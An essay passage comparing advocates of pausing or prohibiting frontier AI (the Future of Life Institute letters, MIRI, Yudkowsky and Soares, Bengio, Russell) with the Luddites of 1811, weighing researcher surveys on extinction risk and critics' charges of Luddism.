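On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, under its president, Tegmark, asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), has collected more than 31,000 signatures. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* lists Musk, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI, among the first signers. Russell and Bengio had advised the institute's staff on the text.

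The Future of Life Institute stressed how little it was asking for. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that companies could continue other research and keep selling their existing systems, and that only "a very small pool of actors" could train such large models anyway. The request was limited, but a model more powerful than GPT-4 was a new technology, and the signers wanted to hold it back. From then on, ITIF's definition fitted them for one part of AI, but it fits Musk awkwardly because he announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

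Atkinson could fairly feel vindicated. A movement that had promised not to slow AI was trying to slow it seven years later, and no leading company paused. The signers say AI had changed faster than they expected. Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago" and that the unexpected acceleration had changed his mind. Someone who simply disliked AI would have had no reason to wait for that acceleration before signing. Bengio speaks only for himself, but the institute also thought by 2023 that AI able to compete with the best people at almost any task might arrive sooner than many had expected.

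On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement that went further than the 2023 call for a pause, which could have ended after six months. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", with no set end date, until there was broad scientific consensus that people could develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton all signed.

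The statement's backers disagreed about whether to call it a ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Tegmark saying that "experts want to ban it" and Russell saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell considers it a demand for adequate safety measures, like those regulators require for medicines. The comparison has some merit, since a drug company can get its product approved. But a medicines regulator publishes the tests a drug must pass, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus or how much public support would be enough. AI researchers disagree so much about these dangers that a consensus might take decades, and a prohibition with conditions that nobody can meet is permanent in practice. ITIF's definition clearly fits the signers here.

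Soares's institute, MIRI, changed its position even more. In June 2015, Soares told ITIF's audience that nobody was asking people to stop doing AI. MIRI (2024) gave its objective as "Shut it Down", by which it meant persuading the major powers to end frontier AI development everywhere. It had moved its main effort from technical alignment research to policy and communications because it believed that nothing less than a worldwide shutdown would prevent humanity's destruction.

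Yudkowsky's 2023 essay for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for shutting down all the large computer clusters used to train the most powerful AI systems. He considered an exception for AI trained only to solve biology problems, but would drop it if it complicated the matter even slightly. His request is limited to AI, but within AI he cares more about a ban that governments can enforce than about saving the useful parts.

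As the requests grew, Atkinson's complaint about "aid and comfort" became more plausible too. Musk and Hawking had mostly been answering interviewers' questions, but in 2025 the institute assembled a large coalition that included Prince Harry, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the right-wing media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt used the occasion to criticise AI that would "turn us all into slop junkies", an objection more to chatbots and video feeds than to superintelligence. Such a campaign gives people with wider objections to AI a bigger audience. But Gordon-Levitt also said he wanted AI tools that help cure diseases, and political coalitions include people who want more than the shared demand.

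### What AI researchers think

Atkinson blamed "luminaries" for frightening the public, and neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher. But the fear is also common among researchers. More than half of those in the 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something comparable, and Alexander reports that 72 percent thought safety research should have a higher priority. Katja Grace has led this survey four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but about half of those optimists still saw at least a 5 percent chance of something as bad as extinction.

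Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey of more than 4,000 researchers, who were asked what worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 answers, only 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk and 4 percent mentioned alignment or control. The most common concern was deliberate misuse by criminals and others, at 10.6 percent, while 7.1 percent mentioned jobs.

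The two surveys asked different questions. A researcher can think that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity and still name fraud or propaganda as the biggest worry, particularly if the catastrophe seems far away. Together, the surveys suggest that many researchers fear extinction but few consider it their main worry. Thinking extinction possible is also very different from wanting a prohibition. The 72 percent who wanted safety research given a higher priority held a view close to what Atkinson himself supported at his panel in 2015. If voicing the fear made someone a Luddite, more than half of the researchers in Grace's survey would qualify, and the label would not help identify AI's opponents.

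### Atkinson's "soft Luddites"

In his 2016 HuffPost article, Atkinson divided modern Luddites into "hardcore" and "soft". He described the hardcore ones, such as Brian Merchant, as open about wanting to stop the machines. The soft ones, he wrote, want to avoid the label, so they begin with the "obligatory" sentence, "It's not that I am opposed to technology," and then predict disaster. He considered both kinds dangerous because companies and legislators listen to them. He was writing about predictions of job losses, but his objection applies equally to people who list the technologies they like and then predict extinction.

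Atkinson was right that a statement of support for technology proves nothing about the speaker. A secret opponent of technology would make it, and so would a sincere enthusiast with one worry, so it should hardly change anyone's opinion of the speaker. For the same reason, it can't count against the speaker, yet Atkinson treated it as a sign of Luddism. When Brynjolfsson and McAfee opened their book by calling digital technology a great boost to humanity, he dismissed this as "requisite".

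Atkinson stretched the accusation to cover an open letter that Brynjolfsson had helped organise, calling it "soft-Luddite" because it asked for more work on businesses in which technology complements workers instead of replacing them. He complained that such appeals had led the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, to favour robots that work alongside people. People who want more of these robots are asking for technology, and disagree with Atkinson only about which kind to build.

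A better version of the objection, which does not assume that anyone is insincere, is that almost everyone who opposes one technology uses many others. Opponents of genetically modified food drive cars, and Kaczynski wrote his manifesto on a typewriter. Petch, in *Luddites*, defends Luddism and says he has often been called a Luddite, yet he embraces "a whole slew of technologies". Big Think's *Tech Luddites* quotes the writer Nicholas Carr's view that people who consider themselves great fans of progress "will change their tune" once it destroys something they care about deeply.

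If Carr is right, listing the technologies they support is a poor defence for people accused of being Luddites. Car dealers sell complicated machines and still wanted to stop Tesla. Everyone thinks their own exception is special, so the accused have to show that theirs follows from a rule they would also apply to other technologies.

### A rule that stops only a few technologies

Yudkowsky and Soares give "scope" as their reason for treating AI differently. They distinguish between gambling with one's own life, the lives of customers, the lives of bystanders and the whole human species. They add that the science of controlling AI is immature and the odds are awful. A similar rule would give irreversible harm far more weight than harm people can repair. Nuclear power would pass this test because even after Chernobyl, other countries could study the accident and build safer reactors. Supersonic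 flight and modified crops would pass easily. A virus engineered to kill most of humanity would fail because few people would survive to learn from the mistake.

Governments have sometimes followed something like this rule, as when they phased out ozone-destroying chemicals and banned biological and chemical weapons. Russell and Tegmark pointed out that biology and chemistry continued to flourish after the weapons bans, which shows that people can stop one use of a science without opposing the science itself. But enforcement can fail. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons and secretly ran a huge programme to develop them. Phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals was relatively easy because manufacturers found substitutes that let people keep using refrigerators. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute unless Moore's safer tools turn out to be good enough.

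The Future of Life Institute prefers a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference at Asilomar in California in 1975, they agreed on rules for continuing safely, and biotechnology then advanced quickly. The halt is a good example of a pause that ended. But the biologists had not yet built an industry on the technique, so AI companies would give up much more by pausing.

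A footnote in the institute's 2023 letter lists human cloning, changes to genes that children inherit, "gain-of-function" research (which can make germs more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics as other technologies that society has paused. Dangerous germs fit a rule about irreversible catastrophe. But a cloned child endangers nobody else, eugenics is more a policy than a technology, and people oppose both mainly for other moral reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares want to raise human intelligence, which might well involve changing inheritable genes. People who agree about stopping frontier AI evidently do not all share one rule.

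One difficulty with the rule is that death is always irreversible. *Against Doom and Pause AI*, by segyges, quotes Bostrom's reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. The best answer is that humanity can change its mind after an unnecessary delay but not after its own extinction. This is a sound reason to treat the two mistakes differently, but it doesn't help patients who die during the delay.

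Critics also doubt that the exception is as narrow as it sounds. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research into a general-purpose technology that already brings large gains in health and productivity, and that armed international bodies would have to enforce the ban. It calls their attitude "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". It is fair to criticise the ban's breadth, especially given how readily Yudkowsky would give up AI built for biology.

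Reason's article also objects to how Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence, which is as the ability to predict the world and steer it. According to Reason, this definition combines understanding with acting and so assumes from the start that a very intelligent machine will try to reshape the world. If this criticism is right, Yudkowsky and Soares have applied a reasonable rule to a danger that does not exist. They would be badly wrong about AI, but that is different from disliking machines, and their critics would need arguments about AI to show the mistake.

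People who make a principled exception to their support for technology should sometimes be worse off for it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that many of their likely readers will dislike their views on coal and medical trials. Amodei wants governments to have a power that could block his own company's models. Musk's record is less convincing, because he signed a letter asking others to pause and then began competing with them. He could argue that a pause makes sense only if everyone joins it, but many of the people he warned could have made the same excuse.

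Anyone who objects to irreversible gambles with AI should apply the same rule to technologies they like, and at least discuss what could go wrong. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests fighting disease by using gene drives, engineered genes that spread through a wild population, to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry it. He says this would be simpler than a campaign to treat millions of people. It may well be a good idea, since malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, but exterminating a species is among the least reversible uses of technology, and he does not discuss the risks in that passage.

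It also matters whether people who want a restriction can say what evidence would end it. The biologists at Asilomar could, and Bengio changed his position as AI improved, though toward more caution. The 2025 statement names conditions for lifting its restriction but doesn't say how to test them. This is still better than the car dealers' position, since no evidence about Tesla's cars would have satisfied them. But the signers could make their case much stronger by describing an experiment or a safety record that would persuade them to let the work go ahead.

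### Compared with the Luddites of 1811

The framework knitters also made distinctions within a technology, objecting to some uses of the wide frame but not others. The 2023 signers accepted GPT-4 but objected to anything more powerful, so they distinguished systems by capability rather than by use. This was less precise than the knitters' approach, because a stronger model could design a medicine or a weapon, and the proposed pause would have stopped both. Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the croppers, who wanted to get rid of the shearing frame altogether.

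The Luddites were defending their own pay and trades, whereas the AI warnings concern human extinction. Some Luddites were already losing income when they began breaking machines, and anyone could check the piece rates that hosiers paid. Extinction would harm everyone, including the people who build AI, but so far it is a prediction. Money could have made up for part of the Luddites' losses, for instance if Parliament had given the croppers pensions, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. These differences give the AI warnings a stronger claim to special treatment if they are true, but also make them much harder to verify.

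Present-day Luddites notice the difference too. An article from early 2024, excerpted in Slashdot's *Luddite Tech Skeptics See Bad Outcomes for Labor and Humanity*, contrasts Yudkowsky, who worries about the biggest threats imaginable, with the neo-Luddites, who have "ground-level concerns" such as employment. In the article, the artist Molly Crabapple says a Luddite rejects the parts of technology meant to "disempower, deskill or impoverish" people. AI companies do not mean to kill anyone, so people who fear extinction fit her definition only loosely. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), Merchant draws on interviews with hundreds of workers and describes AI's effect on them as a continuation of an old power struggle with their bosses.

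Two of the complaints in the 2023 letter were a little like those of the framework knitters. Its signers asked, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" They also wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions.

Many of the people who warn about AI have far more power than the Luddites had. Most Luddites could not vote, and Parliament had outlawed their unions. By the end of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signers of its letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Musk and Amodei own or run companies that make the machines they warn about, whereas the croppers opposed shearing frames owned by men such as William Cartwright. Even so, the signers did not get the pause, and most of the billions of people they believe to be in danger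 have no more say over frontier AI than the croppers had over Cartwright's mill.

The clearest difference in their methods is violence. The AI critics in the table have written letters, books and proposed laws, and some of their allies have resigned from well-paid jobs. None of the critics has smashed a machine or threatened to shoot an owner. The Luddites did both, although the knitters also collected signatures for a bill in Parliament, a tactic much like an open letter. The state's role also differs, because the army protected the machines in 1812, while armed forces might destroy machines under the treaty Yudkowsky wants.

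Selective opposition is a good defence against the charge of disliking technology, and everyone in the table can use it. It is also one of the things they have most in common with the original Luddites. Someone who rejects the name because they object to only one dangerous machine is describing a position that many frame-breakers held. Russell and Tegmark ended their 2015 reply by calling their work "not Luddism, but common sense". The Nottinghamshire knitters, who had rented their machines for years and could tell a good stocking from a bad one, also thought their position was common sense.
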